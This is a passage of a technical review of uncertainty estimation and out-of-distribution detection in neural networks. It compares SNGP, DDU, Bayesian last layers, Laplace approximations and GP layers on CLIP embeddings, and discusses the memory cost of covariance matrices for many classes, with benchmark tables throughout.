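| Variances multiplied by | Confidence, familiar input | Confidence, unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
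| 100 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The order reverses between the first two rows and stays the same for any larger multiplier, while both confidences keep falling. Liu and colleagues found that the kernel amplitude generally had no significant effect on OOD detection, and they suggest this is because the ranking doesn't change. That explanation holds exactly for the variance score but only approximately for the maximum probability, which they used in their main results.

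A method can detect unfamiliar inputs well even when it is poorly calibrated. IsoMax+, the method based on distances to class prototypes, had an expected calibration error of 52.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, but its AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 images was 0.918, higher than SNGP's.

### SNGP's results in 2022

The figures below use the maximum probability and are averages over 10 training runs. The ensemble has 10 networks, or 5 for the bacteria. The last column shows how much SNGP reduces the plain network's share of wrongly ordered pairs (1 minus the AUROC).

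| Familiar data | OOD inputs | Plain network | SNGP | Deep ensemble | Fewer wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (far) | 0.946 | 0.960 | 0.947 | 26% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN (far) | 0.799 | 0.846 | 0.812 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.893 | 0.902 | 0.914 | 8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.814 | 1% |
| CLINC | Out-of-scope requests | 0.897 | 0.969 | 0.964 | 70% |
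| 10 classes of bacteria | 60 unseen classes | 0.640 | 0.672 | 0.671 | 9% |

SNGP beats the ensemble on both far-OOD image tasks but loses to it on both near-OOD ones. A likely reason is that the network embeds near-OOD images among the training images. If it places a pickup truck among the training trucks, the GP variance is low, as it should be for that embedding. Ensemble members differ in all their layers, so they can still disagree about the image.

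Data augmentation helped more than the output layer on one of the near tasks, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. AugMix raised the plain network's AUROC from 0.893 to 0.923, above both SNGP and the ensemble. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, where every method scored between 0.78 and 0.82.

The text result is the most impressive in the table, but Liu and colleagues applied spectral normalization to only one dense layer after BERT's pretrained layers, since they judged that pretraining already preserves distances well enough. They also trained SNGP for fewer epochs than in the original BERT recipe, which may account for part of the difference. GP layers do not always score this well on CLINC. The three that Zhao, Tuo and Tian attached to the smaller DistilBERT in 2026 scored between 0.841 and 0.859, below the plain BERT in the table.

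The bacteria test is the closest to a real application. Biologists discovered the 60 unseen classes after the 10 in the training set, and unknown classes can make up 60 to 80 per cent of the sequences in a real sample. An AUROC of 0.672 means that about a third of the pairs of one known and one unseen sequence are still ranked in the wrong order. As with calibration on this task, SNGP's small gain can't come from the variance, which was close to zero.

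### Changing the score instead of the model

Liu and colleagues also compared four scores on the same trained models. Two use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding lies from the nearest class average, scaled by the spread of the training data. The second of these, the relative version, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together.

| Task | Model | Maximum probability | Dempster–Shafer | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
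|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | Plain | 0.946 | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | SNGP | 0.960 | 0.982 | 0.915 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | Plain | 0.799 | 0.841 | 0.764 | 0.755 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | SNGP | 0.846 | 0.894 | 0.533 | 0.712 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | Plain | 0.795 | 0.804 | 0.780 | 0.809 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | SNGP | 0.798 | 0.784 | 0.576 | 0.804 |

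On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, switching the plain network to the Dempster–Shafer score improves detection almost as much as switching to SNGP, and doing both improves it about twice as much as either change alone. The highest AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, 0.984, came from combining the Dempster–Shafer score with a GP layer, without spectral normalization.

The same score makes SNGP worse on the CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 task, where the plain network with the relative Mahalanobis distance does best. No score is best on every task, so a user who does not know what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive cannot choose the best one in advance. Reporting each task's result with the score that works best there therefore overstates how well a deployed system would perform.

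### Density models on the same embeddings

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposed the Mahalanobis score for networks that have already finished training. It fits one Gaussian to the embeddings of each class, with a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. For an embedding h and class averages μ_c, the score is

min over classes of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

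Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU; Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) keeps SNGP's residual connections and spectral normalization but uses an ordinary softmax layer. After training, it fits a Gaussian with its own covariance to each class's embeddings and uses the total density at an input's embedding to measure how familiar the input is. It measures ambiguity separately, using the softmax entropy.

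Mukhoti and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and averaged over 25 runs. Tiny ImageNet contains reduced-size ImageNet photographs.

| Model and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| SNGP, entropy | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU, density | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

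Here SNGP helps on the near task but not on SVHN, the reverse of the 2022 pattern. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, SNGP did worse than the plain network on Tiny ImageNet, at 0.789 against 0.815. The DUE experiments described earlier also gave SNGP 0.940 on SVHN, but the two papers share an author and may share an implementation. The ensemble scores 0.977 in this table and 0.947 in the 2022 results. That gap is larger than most of the gains discussed, so methods can only be compared safely within one paper.

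DDU's lead over SNGP may be due as much to the choice of uncertainty score as to the model. Mukhoti and colleagues scored SNGP by entropy, but SNGP later reached 0.982 on the same pair of datasets when scored by Dempster–Shafer uncertainty.

Their stronger argument is that softmax entropy cannot separate ambiguous inputs from OOD inputs. They trained on handwritten digits, some deliberately ambiguous, and used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. Softmax entropy was high for the ambiguous digits and took arbitrary values for the clothing. Feature density separated digits from clothing in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalization, but not in two older networks without residual connections, which suffered from feature collapse.

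A GP and a density model make different assumptions about the shape of the data. Suppose one class forms two clusters along a line, at 0 and 10, each with variance 1. A single Gaussian fitted to both has mean 5 and variance 26, so an embedding at 5 has the highest density and is treated as familiar, although no training example is near it. A GP with a length scale of 1 has almost its full prior variance at that point.

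The density model works better when the training embeddings vary more in some directions than in others. If their standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a step of 1 is a tenth of a standard deviation in the first and ten standard deviations in the second. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this difference, while an RBF kernel with one length scale treats the two steps alike.

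The clearest benefit of a GP layer is that it changes the class probabilities. SNGP lowers the classifier's confidence on inputs unlike the training data, which is why it can also improve calibration on corrupted images. A separate density score leaves that confidence unchanged, so someone has to choose a threshold and decide what happens when an input crosses it.

For detection alone, the density model is often sufficient. In the 2022 experiments, the plain network scored 0.994 on photographs of textures with the Mahalanobis distance, while SNGP's best score was 0.988. Using the Mahalanobis distance on SNGP's embeddings can fail badly, with scores of 0.533 and 0.576. Liu and colleagues suggest that GP models keep background features of the images, which dominate the distance.

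### Tests on ImageNet

Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023), in *URL*, tested whether uncertainty estimates still work on new datasets. They trained eleven methods on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 and a medium-sized Vision Transformer, and applied them without further training to photographs of birds, cars and products for sale online. For each photograph, they checked whether its nearest neighbour in the embedding space belonged to the same class. They scored each method by the probability that a photograph whose nearest neighbour is from a different class gets a higher uncertainty than one whose nearest neighbour is from the same class.

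The best method reached 0.569, where 0.5 is chance. A network trained on the new classes reached 0.68. SNGP did slightly better than most methods on the Vision Transformer, but the two best were one that predicts its own loss and one that gives each embedding a variance. Every photograph in this benchmark is unfamiliar, so a method gains nothing by flagging them all and has to separate the hard ones from the easy ones.

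In a separate OOD test, Kirchhof and colleagues measured how well models could distinguish ImageNet images from those in each of the three datasets. Both SNGP and an ordinary network scored by entropy did well. The ordinary network succeeded because unfamiliar images tended to have shorter embeddings, which pull the logits towards zero and the probabilities towards uniform. The theoretical argument for overconfidence concerns inputs whose embeddings grow longer, so it does not apply to these images. A plain network can therefore detect many real OOD images without a distance-aware layer.

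Kirchhof and colleagues found that SNGP and a heteroscedastic classifier both did well on an even mixture of familiar and unfamiliar photographs. However, they tried only ten combinations of settings per method, and they say they may have missed the best settings for SNGP.

In a larger benchmark, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet with a pretrained ResNet-50, using mildly corrupted ImageNet images as the out-of-distribution inputs. For each method that gives a distribution over class probabilities, they tried up to 14 scores and kept the best.

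A shallow ensemble, which shares one network among several output layers, was the best method of that kind, ahead of SNGP and a GP layer without spectral normalization. The Mahalanobis distance came first overall, but it was the only method tuned to detect those corruptions at that strength, and it no longer led at the next level. DDU came last, with an AUROC of 0.675, despite its strong results on CIFAR. Corrupted pictures still show familiar classes, so this ranking may not hold for new kinds of object.

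The benchmark also tested whether the methods can tell unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. A standard formula splits the entropy of the averaged prediction into a part for ambiguity and a part for disagreement between plausible predictions. On ImageNet, the two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all twelve methods to which the formula applies, including SNGP, so in practice they measured nearly the same thing.

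### Blood cells and amyloid plaques

SNGP's largest gains are on medical images. Meleti and Nirschl (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification in Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*, trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch to classify white blood cells and, as a separate task, amyloid plaques (protein deposits) in brain tissue. They scored inputs by maximum probability, drew 1,000 familiar and 1,000 OOD images for each test, and averaged the results over ten seeds.

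| OOD images | Blood-cell model, plain | Blood-cell model, SNGP | Amyloid model, plain | Amyloid model, SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells (Acevedo) | Training source | Training source | 0.710 | 0.905 |
| Blood cells (Jung) | 0.957 | 0.981 | 0.497 | 0.856 |
| Amyloid plaques (Wong) | 0.613 | 0.992 | Training source | Training source |
| Amyloid plaques (Tang) | 0.831 | 0.992 | 0.464 | 0.448 |
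| Colon tissue (2016) | 0.488 | 0.971 | 0.703 | 0.879 |
| Colon tissue (2018) | 0.394 | 0.998 | 0.664 | 0.845 |
| Heart tissue | 0.386 | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.961 |

The plain blood-cell model was usually more confident about heart tissue than about blood cells, a failure that distance awareness should prevent. SNGP eliminated this failure. Monte Carlo dropout barely helped on most tests. It also took six to eight times as long per image as the plain network, while SNGP took 6 to 12 per cent longer. Accuracy on familiar images fell by 0.3 points for blood cells and not at all for plaques.

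But most of these tests are easy. Heart tissue looks nothing like a blood smear, and a crude check on colour might also tell them apart. A hospital is more likely to receive the same kind of sample from another laboratory, as in two of the tests. SNGP's gain was small on the second set of blood cells, and both models scored below chance on the second set of plaques. The two plaque datasets look alike and share their class labels, so high confidence may be appropriate there if the predictions are right. Meleti and Nirschl did not compare SNGP with an ensemble or a Mahalanobis score, either of which might also have done well on the easy tests.

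### Recent GP detectors

One problem the SNGP results leave open is that many detectors need OOD examples to set a threshold. In *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes*, Chen, Sung and Kusari (2024) use a multi-class GP to measure the uncertainty of a network's raw class scores and set the boundary using in-distribution data alone. They report better detection than existing methods when no OOD examples are available in training.

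*Flow-Induced Diagonal Gaussian Processes* (2025) reports that a ResNet-18 with a standard inducing-point GP fails to separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. SNGP also gained almost nothing on this pair of similar datasets. The paper's proposed fix maps the network's features into the space of the inducing points and detects unfamiliar inputs there, in a single pass.

In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg place DDU and DUE in the top tier of methods for OOD detection that need little compute. They based this judgement on published results, and it is hard to reconcile with the 2024 ImageNet benchmark, where DDU came last. The 2025 test on CIFAR-100 and the 2026 biomedical study both used ResNet-18, a small, old design, so they provide little evidence about GP layers on current large backbones. *GP-Adapter* (2026) comes closer by adding a GP to CLIP, a pretrained model of images and text.

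## Is it enough to put a GP on embeddings that are already trained?

Putting a GP on embeddings that are already trained seems to be enough for most purposes. In the most direct comparison so far, a distribution over the last layer's weights gave uncertainty estimates about as useful as those from a distribution over every weight in the network, and it used much less time and memory. The main risk is feature collapse, which no output layer added afterwards can undo.

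### The two-stage recipe

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way, or download one.
2. Freeze its weights, run every training example through it once and store the embeddings.
3. Fit a GP or a Bayesian last layer to the stored embeddings.
4. For a new input, compute the embedding and pass it to the fitted layer.

If the network is frozen, it runs once per training example instead of once per example in every epoch. A ResNet-50 turns each image into 2,048 numbers, so the embeddings of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images take up about 10 GB. An exact GP factors its kernel matrix once for each kernel setting instead of at every training step. Freezing also prevents the overfitting that Ober and colleagues found when the network and GP were trained together, because training can no longer change the embeddings to raise the marginal likelihood.

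In return, the user has to accept the embeddings as they are. It is too late to add residual connections or spectral normalization, and the GP layer treats every embedding as exact, ignoring uncertainty in the weights that produced it.

### A Bayesian last layer is a GP with a linear kernel

A Bayesian last layer keeps the ordinary linear output but gives its weights a distribution. For one logit, f(x) = wᵀh(x). As with SNGP's random features, independent Gaussian priors with variance a² on the weights w make the layer a GP, here with kernel

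k(x, x′) = a² h(x)ᵀh(x′)

This linear kernel is the inner product of two embeddings, scaled by a². After training, the Laplace approximation or another method gives the weights a posterior covariance Σ, and the variance of the logit is h(x)ᵀΣh(x). Σ is a d × d matrix regardless of the number of training examples, and for a ResNet-50 it takes about 17 MB.

The linear kernel behaves very differently from an RBF kernel far from the data. With an RBF kernel, the variance levels off and the mean returns to zero. With a linear kernel, multiplying an embedding by s multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation by s. If the original logit has mean m and variance v, the mean-field formula for two classes gives a confidence that tends to

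sigmoid(|m| / √(πv/8)) ≈ sigmoid(1.6 × |m| / √v)

The limit depends only on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation:

| Mean divided by standard deviation | Confidence far from the data |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.9997 |

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) used this approximation in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* to prove that a two-class ReLU network's confidence far from the training data has an upper limit below 1 when its last-layer weights have a Gaussian distribution. But this limit rises towards 1 as the posterior covariance shrinks, which happens as training data accumulate. A larger prior variance lowers the limit, but also lowers confidence on familiar inputs.

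The linear kernel has two further weaknesses. First, its standard deviation √(hᵀΣh) obeys the triangle inequality, so its value halfway between two embeddings cannot exceed the average of its values at those embeddings. A gap between two training clusters therefore never gets more uncertainty than the clusters themselves, whereas an RBF kernel can give it almost the full prior variance. Second, the standard deviation is proportional to the embedding's length. Kirchhof and colleagues found that unfamiliar images tend to have shorter embeddings, so their raw variance can be lower than that of familiar images, even if their smaller logits still lower the confidence.

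Both weaknesses concern distances between embeddings. The hidden layers can distort the input space, which is how a Bayesian last layer could still be distance-aware on the three-cluster problem described earlier.

### Confidence on extreme inputs

Kristiadi and colleagues tested several image classifiers on random noise with every pixel value multiplied by 2,000. They compared a last-layer Laplace approximation with SV-DKL, whose GP trains together with the network. The table gives the average confidence in per cent.

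| Training data | Plain network | Last-layer Laplace | SV-DKL | Uniform prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 | 99.9 | 58.6 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 17.4 | 56.5 | 10 |
| SVHN | 98.7 | 27.5 | 48.6 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5 | 5.9 | 43.1 | 1 |

The MNIST row shows that a limit below 1 can still be useless in practice. The Laplace approximation did better than the GP on the other three datasets, but Kristiadi and colleagues chose its prior variance partly by its uncertainty on noise images, which gave it an advantage.

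They conclude that the last-layer Laplace approximation generally outperforms SV-DKL, but the AUROC figures on real unfamiliar images are more even. SV-DKL scored higher for the networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (0.986 against 0.964 for CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the unfamiliar images). The Laplace approximation scored higher for those trained on SVHN and CIFAR-100, by a wide margin for CIFAR-100 (0.804 against 0.631, again with SVHN as the unfamiliar images).

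Extending the Laplace approximation from the last layer to all layers helped little. In distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN images, the best whole-network version had an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.964 for the last-layer version. Predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.2 seconds with the plain network, 1.7 seconds with the last-layer approximation and at least 100 seconds with the whole-network versions.

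### Does the rest of the network matter?

*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* takes up this question directly. The researchers linearise a trained network, which means replacing it with a straight-line approximation around its trained weights θ̂:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ̂) + J(x)(θ − θ̂)

J(x) contains the derivative of the output with respect to each weight. A Gaussian distribution over the weights makes the output a GP with kernel J(x)J(x′)ᵀ, known as the neural tangent kernel. If only the last layer's weights vary, J(x) is the embedding and the kernel is linear. The full kernel is therefore this linear kernel plus a contribution from each earlier layer.

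The theoretical part compares the marginal likelihoods of the two kernels for randomly initialised networks, as the number of training examples and the layer widths grow in a fixed ratio. When each layer has many more units than there are training examples, both kernels can reach the best possible value. The linear last-layer kernel cannot reach this value in one regime, when the examples greatly outnumber the units in each layer. Its marginal likelihood then collapses as the assumed label noise goes to zero, while the full kernel can still reach the best value. The labels in this theory are random numbers, and a layer with d weights cannot reproduce far more than d unrelated labels.

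This regime is common in practice. ImageNet, for example, has about 625 training images for each of a ResNet-50's 2,048 final features. The researchers argue that the last layer's disadvantage there comes from random initialisation. When they trained small networks and used the network's own output as the GP's mean, the linear kernel ended with the higher marginal likelihood.

That reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would occur whether or not the earlier layers carried useful uncertainty. Once the network fits its training labels, the GP has almost no residual left to fit, and the marginal likelihood depends almost entirely on the log determinant. The full kernel equals the linear kernel plus a positive semidefinite term, so at the same prior variance and noise its determinant is at least as large and its marginal likelihood is no higher.

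In the experiments, the researchers draw each sample from the GP posterior by adding random noise to the chosen weights and then training the linearised model to reproduce the original network's outputs on the training data. Training removes the noise in the weight directions that the data determine and leaves it in the others. The researchers estimate the variance of a prediction from ten such samples.

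For the last layer, this procedure relies on stopping early. If the training images determined all 2,048 directions exactly, every sample would return to the same weights and the variance would be zero. In practice the embeddings vary little in many directions, and gradient descent hardly moves the weights along them. The uncertainty therefore depends on the training time as well as on the data.

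The table shows results for ResNet-50 networks. The first two numerical columns show how well the variance of the top class probability separates correct predictions from errors, and the next two show how well it separates correct predictions from OOD images.

| Training data | Errors, whole network | Errors, last layer | OOD, whole network | OOD, last layer | Time, whole network | Time, last layer |
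|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.922 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 7.6 min | 0.6 min |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.770 | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.838 | 7.4 min | 0.6 min |
| SVHN | 0.910 | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.904 | 92 min | 5 min |
| ImageNet | 0.813 | 0.811 | 0.796 | 0.773 | 22 h | 10.7 h |

Memory use on ImageNet fell from 66 to 15 GB. A deep ensemble did slightly better than either method on CIFAR-10 (0.909 for OOD images) but took almost 48 hours. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.842 with the whole network and 0.823 with the last layer, a difference within the variation between runs. Using only the last layer took 16 minutes, compared with two and a half hours for the whole network. The last layer also had the better NLL on seven of nine regression datasets.

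The researchers conclude that there is no practical difference in performance between the last layer and the whole network. The figures support this for detecting errors, but the whole network has a small but fairly regular lead in detecting OOD images. It had the higher AUROC in six of the eight combinations of network and image dataset, and in seven when the score was mutual information, a measure of disagreement between samples. Its average lead was between 1 and 2 per cent. On ImageNet, which one leads depends on the score. Under mutual information, the last layer reached 0.918 and the whole network 0.895.

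The image experiments also provide little evidence about calibration. The researchers omit ECE, which they consider flawed, and report the log probability of the correct class, with the size of the variance tuned on held-out images. The two methods score nearly the same on this measure.

### The case for including earlier layers

Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, argue that a Bayesian last layer underestimates epistemic uncertainty because it ignores the earlier layers. Their method, Rich-BLL, approximates the neural tangent kernel without the computation it usually requires. It uses least squares on the training data to find the matrix A that best predicts the earlier layers' gradients from the embedding. It then changes the prior covariance of the last-layer weights from the identity matrix I to I + AᵀA.

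The resulting variance is provably never lower than the standard one, because AᵀA can only add to the prior. Suppose it raises the prior variance in some direction from 1 to 10, and the label noise has variance 1. If no training example covers that direction, the posterior variance also rises from 1 to 10. With ten observations along that direction, it rises only from 0.091 to 0.099. The correction therefore acts mainly on directions with little or no training data, much like a larger kernel amplitude in SNGP, but with a separate multiplier for each direction. Like any other last layer, it cannot undo feature collapse.

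The case depends on the experiments, because a higher variance is not necessarily more accurate. For CIFAR-10, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues used a convolutional network and fitted a version of Rich-BLL to a random subset of the training data.

| Method | NLL | ECE (%) | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayesian last layer | 0.58 | 4.6 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Rich-BLL | 0.56 | 2.9 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
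| SNGP | 0.89 | 2.7 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.31 | 1.3 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.47 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Rich-BLL improves on the standard layer in every column, but dropout beats it in three of the four. All the CIFAR-100 scores are far below the roughly 0.9 that Wide ResNets reach on the same pair of datasets. SNGP's score on CIFAR-100 is close to chance, so this is a poor test of SNGP.

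Another result suggests that the earlier layers may not be what the standard last layer lacks. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues trained on red wines and used white wines as the unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC was 0.88 for the standard last layer, 0.96 for Rich-BLL, and 0.95 for variational Bayesian last layers (VBLL), which also confines its distribution to the final layer but fits it by variational inference. Since VBLL closes most of the gap by fitting the last layer differently, the standard layer's weakness may lie in its settings.

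The two 2026 papers mostly test different things. The theorem about Rich-BLL concerns the size of the variance before any tuning. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* compares the two kernels after rescaling the variance, or with scores that depend only on ranking. In its one-dimensional example, the raw last-layer variance is also too small, and needed scaling by √2,000, compared with √200 for the whole network. So the last layer probably understates uncertainty by default, and tuning a single number probably corrects most of that. Comparing Rich-BLL with a standard last layer whose prior variance had also been tuned would show how much the direction-by-direction correction adds.

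### Retraining ordinary layers as a control

A GP on frozen embeddings differs from an ordinary classifier both in using a GP and in having a separate second stage of training. Jordahn and Olmos (2024), in *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks*, measured the effect of the second stage without a GP. They trained a Wide ResNet, froze its convolutional layers, replaced the output layer with three new fully connected layers and trained those on the same data. A variational version also adds Gaussian noise to the last hidden layer during training and averages over ten samples at test time.

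| Dataset | Model | ECE (%) | NLL | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain network | 5.9 | 0.494 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 4.4 | 0.297 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained layers | 2.2 | 0.248 | 0.874 |
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained, variational | 1.3 | 0.262 | 0.821 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain network | 21.7 | 2.259 | 0.785 |
| CIFAR-100 | Temperature scaling | 15.2 | 1.371 | 0.778 |
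| CIFAR-100 | Retrained layers | 7.1 | 1.133 | 0.823 |
| CIFAR-100 | Retrained, variational | 5.8 | 1.202 | 0.791 |

Retraining hardly changed accuracy. It cut ECE on SVHN from 3.5 to 0.4 per cent. It also lowered ECE on corrupted images, from 40.5 to 17.4 per cent on CIFAR-100-C. Detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but better on CIFAR-100.

The same architecture trained in one stage had an ECE of 6.7 per cent on CIFAR-10, so the extra layers do not explain the gain. Jordahn and Olmos suggest that one-stage training can keep moving the embeddings away from the decision boundaries, which raises the network's confidence, and that freezing the embeddings prevents this. Early stopping may also contribute, because the new layers reached their best validation loss after little more than one epoch on average, which left their weights little time to grow.

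The lead over temperature scaling is probably smaller than the table suggests. Guo and colleagues reached a calibration error of 1.3 per cent on CIFAR-100 with temperature scaling alone, so the table's 15.2 per cent suggests that the temperature was poorly fitted. Even so, anyone who reports better calibration from a GP on frozen embeddings should also retrain an ordinary output layer on them, because the improvement could come from the second stage of training rather than from the GP.

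This concern is smaller for pretrained networks. Jordahn and Olmos fine-tuned a pretrained Vision Transformer on Tiny ImageNet and then retrained its output layers. The plain version of this retraining raised ECE from 2.2 to 3.5 per cent, while the variational version lowered it only to 2.0 per cent.

### GPs on CLIP embeddings

CLIP maps images and text into the same embedding space and classifies an image by comparing its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". The embeddings all have length 1, so the argument about embeddings that grow without limit does not apply. A linear kernel gives every input the same prior variance. The distance between two embeddings is bounded, so the value of an RBF kernel with a fixed length scale cannot get arbitrarily close to zero. Two embeddings at right angles are 1.41 apart, which gives a kernel value of 0.37 at a length scale of 1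 and 0.02 at a length scale of 0.5.

*GP-Adapter* fits small GPs to these embeddings without changing CLIP. Each class gets one GP with an RBF kernel on up to 16 example images and another with a linear kernel on seven text prompts. Every regression target is 1, so the mean is high near the examples of the class and falls away from them. The method averages the two means, with a weight of 0.15 on the images, and applies the softmax across classes. It then multiplies the largest probability by

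1 + (largest variance − smallest variance) / (largest variance + smallest variance)

where the largest and smallest are taken over the classes. A familiar image is close to one class and far from the rest. If its variances range from 0.1 to 0.9, the factor is 1.8. An unfamiliar image is far from every class, and a range from 0.8 to 0.9 gives only 1.06.

Separate GPs also save memory. With 1,000 classes and 16 images each, the kernel matrices hold 256,000 numbers in total, compared with 256 million for a single GP on all 16,000 images.

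When the targets are identical, the marginal likelihood keeps rising as the kernel correlates the examples more strongly. *GP-Adapter* therefore discards any length scale whose log marginal likelihood exceeds −5. Removing this cap lowered the average AUROC of the best version from 0.936 to 0.929.

The tests use ImageNet as the familiar data and four OOD datasets of species, scenes, places and textures. MCM uses CLIP as it is, with no training examples. CoOp learns better prompts from 16 images per class, and LoCoOp also trains the prompts to ignore image backgrounds. The false alarm rate is the share of familiar images flagged when the threshold is set to flag 95 per cent of the OOD images.

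| Method | Average AUROC | False alarms (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.908 | 42.8 | 68.5 |
| CoOp | 0.916 | 37.2 | 71.9 |
| LoCoOp | 0.929 | 33.4 | 71.6 |
| GP-Adapter | 0.921 | 36.0 | 70.3 |
| GP-Adapter with CoOp | 0.932 | 31.4 | 72.1 |
| GP-Adapter with LoCoOp | 0.936 | 30.2 | 71.5 |

By itself, GP-Adapter performs between the two prompt-learning methods, without any gradient-based training. It needs about eight images per class to beat MCM consistently. The variance factor helped modestly with standard prompts but substantially with CoOp's, perhaps because learned prompts make CLIP more confident.

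The experiments do not measure calibration, and the probabilities cannot be used as confidences as they stand. If the mean were 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other 999, the softmax would give the correct class a probability of only 0.3 per cent. The score can still be used to rank images.

Other methods for frozen image-and-text models use different distributions. *GeoFlowVLM* (Nautiyal, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods similar to the models discussed here. GroVE uses GPs, but only to measure ambiguity, such as when one caption fits many images. BayesVLM applies a Laplace approximation to the projection layers that produce the embeddings, so it needs access to the model's internal layers.

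Their own method learns the density of paired image and text embeddings, and scores a prediction by the density at the image and its predicted class. They tested it on five datasets with two pretrained models, letting the classifier answer only when it was most certain. It beat an earlier density model in all ten settings and had the highest accuracy of all the methods in seven. The *GP-Adapter* experiments do not include a density model fitted to the same few examples, so they do not show whether the GP itself makes the difference.

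## What happens with hundreds or thousands of classes?

GP output layers can handle ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but only with shortcuts that discard most of the covariance between classes. The full Laplace approximation would need a matrix of about 4.2 TB. SNGP instead uses a 4.2 MB matrix, which gives every class the same variance. The classifiers known to have reached 20,000 or 30,000 classes estimate how noisy the labels are and contain no GP.

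### The full covariance matrix

With C classes, SNGP's output layer has R weights per class, or CR in all. The Laplace approximation needs the curvature of the loss for every pair of these weights.

Take one training example with features φ and class probabilities p_1 to p_C. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − 1 if k is the correct class and p_k otherwise. Differentiating again, with respect to the logit of class j, gives p_k(1 − p_k) if j = k and −p_k p_j if not. Each logit is φᵀβ_k, so the curvature with respect to the weights is the same number times φφᵀ. Liu and colleagues sum over the training examples and add the prior to get a precision matrix of C × C blocks, each of size R × R:

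block (k, k) = I + Σ p_k(1 − p_k) φφᵀ

block (k, j) = −Σ p_k p_j φφᵀ

The off-diagonal blocks link every pair of classes, because raising one logit lowers the probabilities of all the others. The link is strongest between classes that the network confuses.

Suppose there are two classes and 1,000 training examples that share a feature vector u of length 1, and the model gives each example probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. In the direction of u, each diagonal block contributes 91 and each off-diagonal block contributes −90. The table compares the full matrix with a version that drops the off-diagonal blocks, leaving a separate matrix for each class.

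| Covariance | Variance of each logit | Variance of their difference |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 0.503 | 0.011 |
| One matrix per class | 0.011 | 0.022 |

In the full matrix, each logit looks uncertain because the data don't constrain the two logits' shared level. The softmax depends only on their difference, which the data determine well. Separate matrices double the variance of that difference, a fairly small error. They also suit the mean-field formula, which uses each logit's own variance. With the full matrix, that variance would include uncertainty about the shared level, which doesn't affect the softmax.

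Mucsányi and colleagues train with binary cross-entropy. Each term of that loss depends on a single logit, so the off-diagonal blocks of the Laplace covariance are zero, and one matrix per class specifies it completely.

### How much memory each version takes

The figures in the next table are for 1,024 random features and 4 bytes per entry. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,800 classes. In the last row, each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary is a class.

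| Classes | Full matrix | One matrix per class | Kronecker factors | One shared matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.42 GB | 42 MB | 4.2 MB | 4.2 MB |
| 100 | 42 GB | 0.42 GB | 4.2 MB | 4.2 MB |
| 1,000 | 4.2 TB | 4.2 GB | 8.2 MB | 4.2 MB |
| 21,800 | 2,000 TB | 92 GB | 1.9 GB | 4.2 MB |
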